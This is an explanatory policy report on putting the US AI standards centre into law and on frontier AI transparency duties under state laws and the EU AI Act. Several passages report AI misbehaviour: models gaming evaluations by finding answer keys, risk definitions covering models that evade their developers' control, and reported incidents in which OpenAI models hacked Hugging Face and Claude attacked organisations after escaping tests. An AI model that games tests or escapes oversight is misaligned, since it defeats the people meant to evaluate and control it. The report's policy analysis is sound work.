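# Putting national AI institutes and frontier AI transparency duties into law

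## What national AI institutes are and what a statute would add

A national AI institute is a government body that develops standards for artificial intelligence and tests the most advanced AI models. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute. Both governments created their institutes in 2023 by executive decision rather than legislation. Members of the US Congress now want to base CAISI's existence, functions and powers on a statute, which only Congress could rewrite or repeal. Some also want to put legal duties on the companies that build the largest models. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed no such law.

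### What an institute does

Most of the unit's work is testing. NIST's web page on it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* (a recent name, whose history comes below), lists six tasks, four of which concern evaluations. An evaluation is a structured trial in which testers set a model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how far it gets. The unit's staff concentrate on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They examine both American and foreign systems, and look for hidden backdoors in the foreign ones. In 2026 they assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose trained parameters anyone can download.

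NIST maintains the national standards of measurement, and *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a July hearing, describes its research as a source of measurement, calibration and quality-assurance methods for American commerce. AI testing needs the same measurement science, because a score means little until someone has shown what it measures. A model that finds the answer key will score well without having the skill, and CAISI's research blog has an article on this kind of cheating.

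An institute also depends on developers, since a company can decline to hand over an unreleased model. CAISI gets access through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI's last task on NIST's list, which has little to do with testing, is to represent American interests abroad against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

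NIST's guidelines are voluntary, and so are the technical standards it supports, which it describes as "market-driven". A company that ignores a voluntary standard breaks no law, and no official can fine it for that alone. It may still lose customers who ask for conformity, and a court may treat the standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Binding rules come from a legislature, or from an agency using power the legislature gave it, and breaking one can lead to a penalty or an order.

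A statute need not produce binding rules. Congress directed NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework, one of the agency's main AI guidelines, and companies are free to disregard it. Congress could likewise establish CAISI by law and direct it to publish standards without changing any developer's obligations.

### Origins and names

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as well. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, also dates the US institute's founding to 2023, but FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* dates it to late 2024.

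In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Trump administration officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standard-setting. About a year later NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the consortium of companies and universities it had set up alongside the institute, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported.

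On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By late November, NIST's website listed CAISI as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The bills to codify the center predate the order and still use the initials CAISI.

The order, as published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, covers correspondence, websites, reports and "other non-statutory documents". A president can rename a unit that exists only on the executive's own authority, but a name written into law would stay there until Congress changed it. The same applies to the unit's functions, which matter more than its name. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led much of the House's work on AI, argued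 at a hearing that the institute had kept "many of the same functions" under both presidents, and that it was unhealthy for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency".

### What a statute can add

Most obviously, a statute would protect an institute's existence. Congress has not formally authorised CAISI, so a future Commerce Secretary could close it or fold it into another office. An act of Congress would take that choice away from the executive, though it would not guarantee the centre any staff.

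An act would also fix the centre's mission, on which supporters of codification do not quite agree. Obernolte values the evaluations, which he called essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", the agencies that each supervise one part of the economy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same hearing that codification was an important part of the administration's AI agenda, but he wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards, which he saw as NIST's strength. If Congress lists both jobs without ranking them, the head of the centre will decide how to divide staff between them.

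Money takes two steps in US law. An authorisation is permission to spend up to a certain sum. An appropriation is the separate vote, normally an annual one, that provides the money. The figures for CAISI show how far apart the two can lie:

| Figure | Amount | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | up to $10 million | appropriation |
| Fiscal 2027, president's budget | $27 million | request |
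| House Science Committee bill, fiscal 2027–2032 | $20 million a year | proposed authorisation |
| Great American AI Act draft, fiscal 2027–2029 | $100 million a year | proposed authorisation |

If Congress passed the committee's bill and then appropriated $10 million again, CAISI could spend only that $10 million. The other $10 million authorised by the bill would remain unfunded. Congress can also fund the centre without an authorising act, as it did for fiscal 2026. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the congressional statement as giving the centre "up to $10,000,000", whereas NIST's AI research in general got at least $55 million.

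Supporters of the centre can still cite an authorised amount when they argue for funding, so they debate how large it should be. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient", offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, and withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. The appropriation for fiscal 2027 was also undecided. The fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of the spending bill on 12 November.

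Hiring powers matter because an institute competes with AI companies for the same few specialists. A legislature can let it recruit outside ordinary civil-service procedure and limit how often it does so. Obernolte's bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. He proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too, again because the right number was unclear. For comparison, the president's budget for 2027 would fund 34 new positions across NIST's AI-related work.

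A statute could affect companies most by changing the rules on government access to their models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to design a framework for early government access to certain frontier models. A developer that chooses to take part would let officials examine a model first, for at most 30 days, and only then release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants Congress to require developers to give this access.

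Rulemaking is the power to issue regulations that have the force of law. It lets an agency revise a technical threshold without waiting for a new act, but it also means legislators hand the decision to officials. Enforcement means fines, lawsuits or orders to stop. NIST's description of CAISI mentions neither power, and Congress could create both but give them to another body, keeping the institute purely technical. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier developers, would give the Secretary of Commerce the emergency power to suspend a model, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

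### The duties proposed for developers

The proposed duties fall on companies that make frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more computation than a legal threshold, which in most US texts is 10^26 arithmetic operations. Running continuously at full speed, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that threshold in just under twelve days. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model, and the heavier duties usually apply only to developers above a certain level of revenue or spending.

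The harm in view is catastrophic risk. The wording differs from law to law, but in the US texts it comes to a foreseeable risk of mass casualties, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Legislators have proposed four duties to deal with it:

- A frontier AI framework is the developer's written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its models. Publication commits the company to rules that others can hold it to.
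- A transparency report comes out when the developer releases a model and gives the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. It lets users, researchers and officials see what the company knew at the time.
- An incident report tells the government about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run it) or a loss of control over the model. The purpose is to let officials respond while a response can still help.
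- Outside verification puts someone other than the developer in charge of checking, so that the public does not have to rely on the company's word.

Verification can mean a compliance audit, in which an outsider checks whether the developer follows its own published framework. A company can pass such an audit by following a weak framework. Verification can also mean review by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government that would judge whether the developer's risk controls are adequate.

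Some states have already enacted frontier AI transparency duties, so a federal act has to specify whether it preempts, or overrides, state law. It can set a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, or a floor, which allows them.

### Three positions and the calendar

Legislators disagree on how much one statute should cover. The narrowest approach would establish CAISI in law as a centre for standards and testing but keep developers' cooperation voluntary, as in the Obernolte bill that the House Science Committee approved unanimously on 25 June 2026. A broader approach would also require frontier developers to publish, report and submit to outside verification, as the FRONTIER Act would. The most demanding approach would have the government itself test models before release and give it the power to hold them back or halt them. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act is one bill that would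 do this.

The bills are harder to classify than the positions. The FRONTIER Act includes an emergency power to suspend a model, which draws on the case for government control, yet Obernolte sponsors both that bill and the narrow one. The positions also don't follow party lines, since all three of these bills have supporters from both parties.

All of these bills belong to the 119th Congress and lapse when it ends in early January 2027. To continue, sponsors must reintroduce them and committees must vote again, because June's unanimous vote will have no formal effect on a successor bill. The next Congress will also have a very different membership. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reported the morning after the 3 November 2026 midterms that Democrats had won both chambers. By 1 December the margins stood at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least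 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

AI had some part in the result. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The firm expects the new majorities to press for legislation on frontier model safety, but regards the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because a Republican president remains in office. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The Democrats are four Senate votes short of 60 and eleven short of 67.

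On the administration's record so far, a bill that only codifies CAISI seems the most likely to be signed, since Kratsios has endorsed the idea. Compulsory government review is much less likely, given what the June order rules out. The disclosure bills are harder to judge, partly because their text is still changing. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, is reworking it so that it would displace only less strict state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. That might suit the new House majority, but the bill would still need at least four Republican votes in the Senate.

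## The transparency laws already enacted

Trahan's change would matter because three states have already passed their own transparency laws. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York settled the final text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in July. The European Union's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The European Commission enforces those duties through its AI Office.

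| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | same | same | providers of models with systemic risk |
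| Public documents | framework, transparency report | same | same, plus audit report | training-content summary; under the code of practice, some summaries of risk documents |
| Grounds for redaction | trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other law | same | same | most risk documents go to the regulator, not the public |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | none in the act | yes | general EU directive |
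| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency, and for incidents also the attorney general | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### One template in three states

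California Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed a different bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Before the law took effect, the legislature repealed it and substituted one close to California's. Illinois lawmakers used nearly the same definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts as sharing one "core regulatory template".

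All three acts apply to every frontier developer, but they put most of the duties on a "large frontier developer". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Computation used for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer can cross the threshold by fine-tuning a model that began below it. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, a limit that may help it withstand legal challenges, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

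All three states define catastrophic risk the same way. The risk must involve either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damage above the $1 billion threshold. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices, however large, does not count as damage. A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

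The main document is the framework, which a large developer must write, publish on its website and comply with. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model may have reached one, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models in use inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. The acts do not bar it from weakening the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

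California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE text, requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The New York wording might make a vague framework easier to challenge, though no court has ruled on this yet.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for substantially modified models as well as new ones. Every report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a release. The Illinois General Assembly's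 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the summaries in machine-readable form.

Illinois requires large developers to provide these summaries from January 2027, but the summaries concern assessments made under a framework that the state does not require until January 2028. The gap should matter little in practice, because a company of that size that does business in California already needs a framework there.

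Some of the most useful information is not made public. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Outsiders may not know these models exist. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but in New York and Illinois the receiving office must agree to it. All three legislatures exempted the summaries from public-records law.

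Developers may also redact what they publish, on the grounds listed in the table. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the purpose of the redaction allows, and keep the full text for five years. No official has to approve a redaction beforehand, so the developer makes the first judgement about what counts as a trade secret. The retained copy is mainly useful to an attorney general who later disputes that judgement. In Illinois, the outside auditor required from 2028 will also see the full text.

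Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements, in the required documents or elsewhere, about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

### Whistleblowers, recipients and penalties

California and Illinois protect a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would include a safety researcher but might not include an engineer in another department. A developer may not retaliate against covered employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting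 channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Other employees have some protection under general employment law. Illinois amended its Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith, and the California Legislature preserved the rights that other employees already had.

California also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Earlier drafts of New York's act contained whistleblower protections and an audit requirement, according to MultiState, but the final act has neither. Employees there must rely on other laws for protection.

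California and Illinois have developers send the reports to their emergency-management agencies. New York is creating an office inside its financial regulator to receive them. That office will have the power to make rules, including additional reporting or publication requirements, and could, for instance, order developers to send it their frameworks directly. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the main definitions, which the legislature would have to adopt. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

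New York and Illinois also have a requirement close to registration. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, a large developer must file a statement of its ownership and contacts and pay its share of the cost of administering the law. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The filing does not involve official approval of any model, so the requirement is far from licensing in the usual sense.

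Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. They cover a missing or deficient document, a prohibited false statement, an unreported incident and a failure to follow the company's own framework. A smaller frontier developer that releases a model without a transparency report breaks the law in all three states, but the penalty sections do not apply to it.

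All three state laws also let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard, once the state designates one at least as strict as its own. In Illinois, following a designated standard can satisfy the whole act if the standard also requires equivalent audits.

### The European duties

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue test. A company can therefore owe the full EU duties for a model that falls outside all three state acts.

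Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it). The provider must assess and reduce the risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out. Releasing the model under an open licence does not remove these duties. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period.

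The Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to address five kinds of large-scale harm, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Three of them roughly match SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk: incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, offensive cyber operations, and models that escape human control. That definition does not cover the other two, manipulation of people and damage to their fundamental rights, so a developer could comply with SB 53 without assessing either.

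The act states its duties in general terms, and a code of practice explains how companies can meet them. Independent experts drafted the code, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

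Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a company-wide framework and a report on each model, and gives both to the AI Office. It publishes summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The EU regulator can therefore expect more detail than California's emergency office. The public may get less than under SB 53, which requires developers to publish the framework itself online.

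Employees and customers can also report to the regulator. The act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

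The EU's sanctions are much heavier than the American ones. The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of the same revenue. Fines for multiple violations can add up, but SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a framework missing for six months would count as one or many.

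### Who sets the standard

The state acts largely hold a developer to a framework it writes itself. California's SB 53, for example, requires a developer to describe its approach to outside assessment but sets no minimum amount. Suppose a company's framework commits it to hiring outside evaluators only when its own staff lack the necessary expertise, and the company decides in good faith that they never lack it. If the company publishes this policy, follows it and discloses that no outside evaluators took part, the state's attorney general has little to sue over.

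Suppose a competitor promises an outside evaluation of every model and skips one. It has done more testing than the first company, but it has failed to comply with its own framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less, although customers, investors and employees may press the company to promise more.

Under the EU code, both companies would need qualified independent evaluators to test for systemic risk. A company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and could not find any. A company can decline to sign the code, but it must then show that it meets the act's duties in another way. The Commission does not have to accept the company's own policy as the measure of compliance, and it can evaluate the model itself if the documents it receives are insufficient.

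The contrast has limits. Some state duties, such as incident reporting, the ban on false statements and the required contents of a transparency report, do not depend on the framework. European signatories also write their own frameworks and set the level of risk they will accept. But an EU regulator can question that level, while the state acts give an attorney general no clear standard for doing so.

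### Enforcement up to December 2026

Only California could have enforced its act so far, because the New York and Illinois acts do not take effect until January 2027. A penalty in California requires a civil suit by the attorney general, and whether the office has brought one in the act's first eleven months is unverified. Outsiders have little other information, because incident reports and employee complaints are confidential. Annual summaries of both, without names, begin in January 2027 and should at least show whether any have been filed.

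The EU's AI Office sent its first information requests within a month of gaining its powers. The date was 24 August according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. He says the office assumed in its requests that companies had used that time to prepare their documents and either sign the code or find another way to comply.

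Mondaq separates the requests into two groups. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-content summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 instead links the figure of 30 to safety and security, and adds that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission has not named the recipients. A request does not imply that a company has broken the law, but an incorrect or misleading answer can lead to a fine.

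Two disclosures over the summer gave the Commission more to ask about. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (quoted from the news agency AFP in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

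The Commission asked both companies about the incidents in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them as early as December, though possibly not until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As far as published accounts show, by 4 December the Commission had not fined any provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act or ordered one to restrict or withdraw a model.

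These cases would also test how far the act applies to a company's internal activities. It has exemptions for research, and the models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The state acts cover internal use more explicitly, requiring large developers to address it in their frameworks and report on it.

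Draft EU procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). If the EU adopts the draft, a case over conduct in the summer of 2026 could stay open well into the 2030s.

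## The case for a statutory standards centre with voluntary testing

The narrowest American proposal would make testing by CAISI voluntary for every company. CAISI could not demand documents from developers or fine them, as the EU's AI Office can. Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced such a bill, S. 3952, on 26 February 2026. Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat John Hickenlooper co-sponsored it. Obernolte's House bill, H.R. 9363, takes the same approach. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios supports putting the centre into law, and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, has urged the Senate to "move swiftly" on the Young bill.

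### Why supporters want testing to stay voluntary

Supporters value continuity because a testing body gets better with practice if it keeps its staff and methods. Obernolte told the January hearing that the government needs something with a "long-term mission", MeriTalk reported. Austin Carson, who runs the policy group SeedAI, called the foundation of American AI leadership "institutional, not just industrial" and predicted that ties between government, industry and researchers would "compound over decades". His comments appear in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of endorsements published by the Office of Sen. Todd Young.

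A statute may not be enough to keep a body active. A 2020 law by Young and Cantwell created the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. When the senators reintroduced their current bill in February, the committee had not met in public since Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*.

Supporters also expect companies to share more with a body that cannot punish them. A developer that lets CAISI examine an unreleased model exposes trade secrets and perhaps evidence of a dangerous flaw. If CAISI could fine the developer, the developer would have a reason to share less. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) therefore gives NIST no new enforcement authority. A company may mark material as confidential, so that only the company and the centre can access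 it and it is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. NIST may release information from that material only in aggregated form, with identifying details removed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) goes further. It would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information that a company shares with the centre to regulate the company's related activities. If a developer told the centre that its model had helped testers with a step in making a pathogen, a state agency could not base a new requirement for that developer on the disclosure. The bill does not define "regulate", so a court might have to decide whether the ban also covers a lawsuit under an existing state law.

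Only Congress, not CAISI, can give companies these protections. The Freedom of Information Act already exempts trade secrets, but its separate exemption for records protected by another statute requires Congress to pass that statute. A Commerce Secretary also cannot forbid a state to use information it receives. The need for these protections may be the best reason to legislate even if testing stays voluntary.

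Many regulators will need to judge AI products, and few can afford their own laboratory. The centre would develop a test method, and an agency that already supervises hospitals or aircraft could adopt it under its existing powers. Companies that might otherwise have faced several methods would then face one. Kratsios told the January hearing that good standards would "empower the proliferation of this technology across many industries". S. 3952 directs the centre to produce resources for agencies that want to run their own evaluations. The centre would also meet agencies and companies twice a year, partly to speed up national standards in fields such as biotechnology, agriculture and health care.

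A standards centre works best where a regulator already exists. No federal agency has general authority over the training of frontier models, so there might be no regulator to adopt a good standard for preventing loss of control. The House bill also bars regulators from using information that developers volunteer, which limits the "toolbox" that Obernolte wants to give sector regulators. They could still use the centre's methods and its findings on models it tested without company help.

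The sponsors say little about compliance costs for smaller firms, though S. 3952 has several provisions meant to help them. The bill's stated purposes include "ensuring companies of all sizes can succeed and thrive". It would create federal testbeds, or facilities for repeatable trials, whose staff would design some tests that need little computing power. A start-up without an evaluation team could use these tests or bring its model to a testbed. Young's office says the bill's public datasets would also help small and medium businesses (Office of Sen. Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026).

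The small-firm argument supports free testing better than it opposes binding duties. Most duties in the state laws apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a typical start-up is exempt from them. The argument would be stronger against a federal law without such a threshold.

### Three versions of the centre

Obernolte and Trahan released a third text, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. Section 102 would establish the centre, and other sections would impose binding duties on developers. The table draws on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. For H.R. 9363, it uses the substitute text dated 22 June, three days before the House Science Committee's vote.

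| | S. 3952 | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Location | NIST | NIST, with an optional study of a move | Department of Commerce |
| Director | no rules for appointment | appointee of the Commerce Secretary | appointee of the Commerce Secretary |
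| Authorised money | no sum for the centre | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Specialist hiring | NIST's limit rises from 15 experts to 30 | up to 15 experts, paid at most the vice president's salary | special hiring powers, with pay above the usual federal scale |
| Power over companies | no new enforcement power | no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement power | licensing of outside verifiers |

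Under S. 3952, the centre's mission is to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. Its 17 functions include work on testing methods and defences against cyberattack, detecting AI-generated images, and listing occupations that need more trained workers. A small staff could not do all of this well, and the bill does not rank the functions. The draft repeats much of the list and adds analysis of audit reports on frontier developers.

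The Senate bill puts most of the hands-on testing in a separate programme that NIST and the Department of Energy would run together. The programme would give priority to security risks such as autonomous cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could use classified facilities at the national laboratories. Companies that sell foundation models (broadly trained models that others can adapt to many tasks) could volunteer them for testing. The confidentiality clause may contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it allows only the company and NIST to see confidential material about a model, which would exclude Energy Department staff who were helping to test it.

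H.R. 9363 concentrates on security. The centre's director would set up a process for voluntary agreements under which the centre could run classified or unclassified evaluations. The centre would also assess models from "foreign adversaries", a legal category that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but companies located in those countries could not sign agreements. The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council.

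The House bill would give the centre and several security agencies 180 days to publish a definition of the systems it covers, based on capabilities that matter for national or economic security rather than the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. They could include a specialised biological model that took far less computation to train than a frontier model, and could change the definition without a new act.

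The committee's staff revised the bill shortly before the vote. An earlier print dated 16 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required the centre to publish standards after consulting developers. The substitute drops that requirement, and the centre would only support standards work in NIST's laboratories. The new name also replaces "Standards" with "Security", though an entry at the end of the bill still uses the old name. Kratsios had asked for the opposite emphasis in January, so his support for codification does not guarantee that the White House would accept this version.

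Another weakness of the Senate bill, S. 3952, is that it does not authorise any particular sum for the centre. SIIA endorsed the bill but complained that NIST lacks the resources of the UK AI Security Institute, which SIIA says has ten times the staff and funding. If SIIA was comparing the British budget with CAISI's $10 million for fiscal 2026, matching it would take about $100 million a year, the amount in the Great American AI Act draft. That draft would also let the centre collect fees from verifiers and large developers, which could make it less dependent on annual appropriations.

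The House bill also weakens the case for continuity because its provisions on the centre expire five years after enactment. If it became law in 2027, they would last through the change of president in January 2029 but expire in 2032. The Commerce Secretary could then keep the centre open on executive authority, as now, but the legal protection for information shared under the act might be in doubt. The Senate bill sets no expiry date for the centre, although the joint testing programme would end after seven years.

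An expiry date forces Congress to review the centre, and it may win over members who are reluctant to create a permanent body. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, was thinking about those members' votes when he postponed the debate over funding in June. Roll Call reported that he supported a higher authorisation but wanted one that would not "undermine future progress on the bill".

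The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version of the Young–Cantwell bill by voice vote in 2024, but the bill got no further. Its backers had hoped to attach it to that year's defence policy bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year and often adds unrelated measures to it. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which H.R. 9363 would amend, became law that way. The 2024 AI bill was left out after a few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz of Texas, objected, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*.

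Young's office says the 2026 version better fits the Trump administration, citing the president's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's renaming of the centre. As of 4 December 2026, it is unverified whether either chamber has held further votes on S. 3952 or H.R. 9363, or whether negotiators have put similar language into this year's defence bill.

### The June order and the September accord

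The Trump administration has set up voluntary arrangements without Congress. According to FedScoop, it used an executive order of 2 June to request early access to AI models for oversight. The order's 30-day access period is a maximum, so a developer could offer only a week.

The order rules out mandatory licensing and preclearance, so a developer that refuses access can still release its model, and testers who find a problem must persuade the company to fix it. The next president could also revoke the order. A statute like H.R. 9363 would also keep access voluntary, but it would add confidentiality protections that an order cannot create.

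On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which deals with how companies govern themselves. The signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Microsoft did not sign, although it had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models.

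The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026). A company that abandoned its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. That may deter companies while the president cares about the accord, but it gives a future administration few ways to hold them to it.

### Developers who decline

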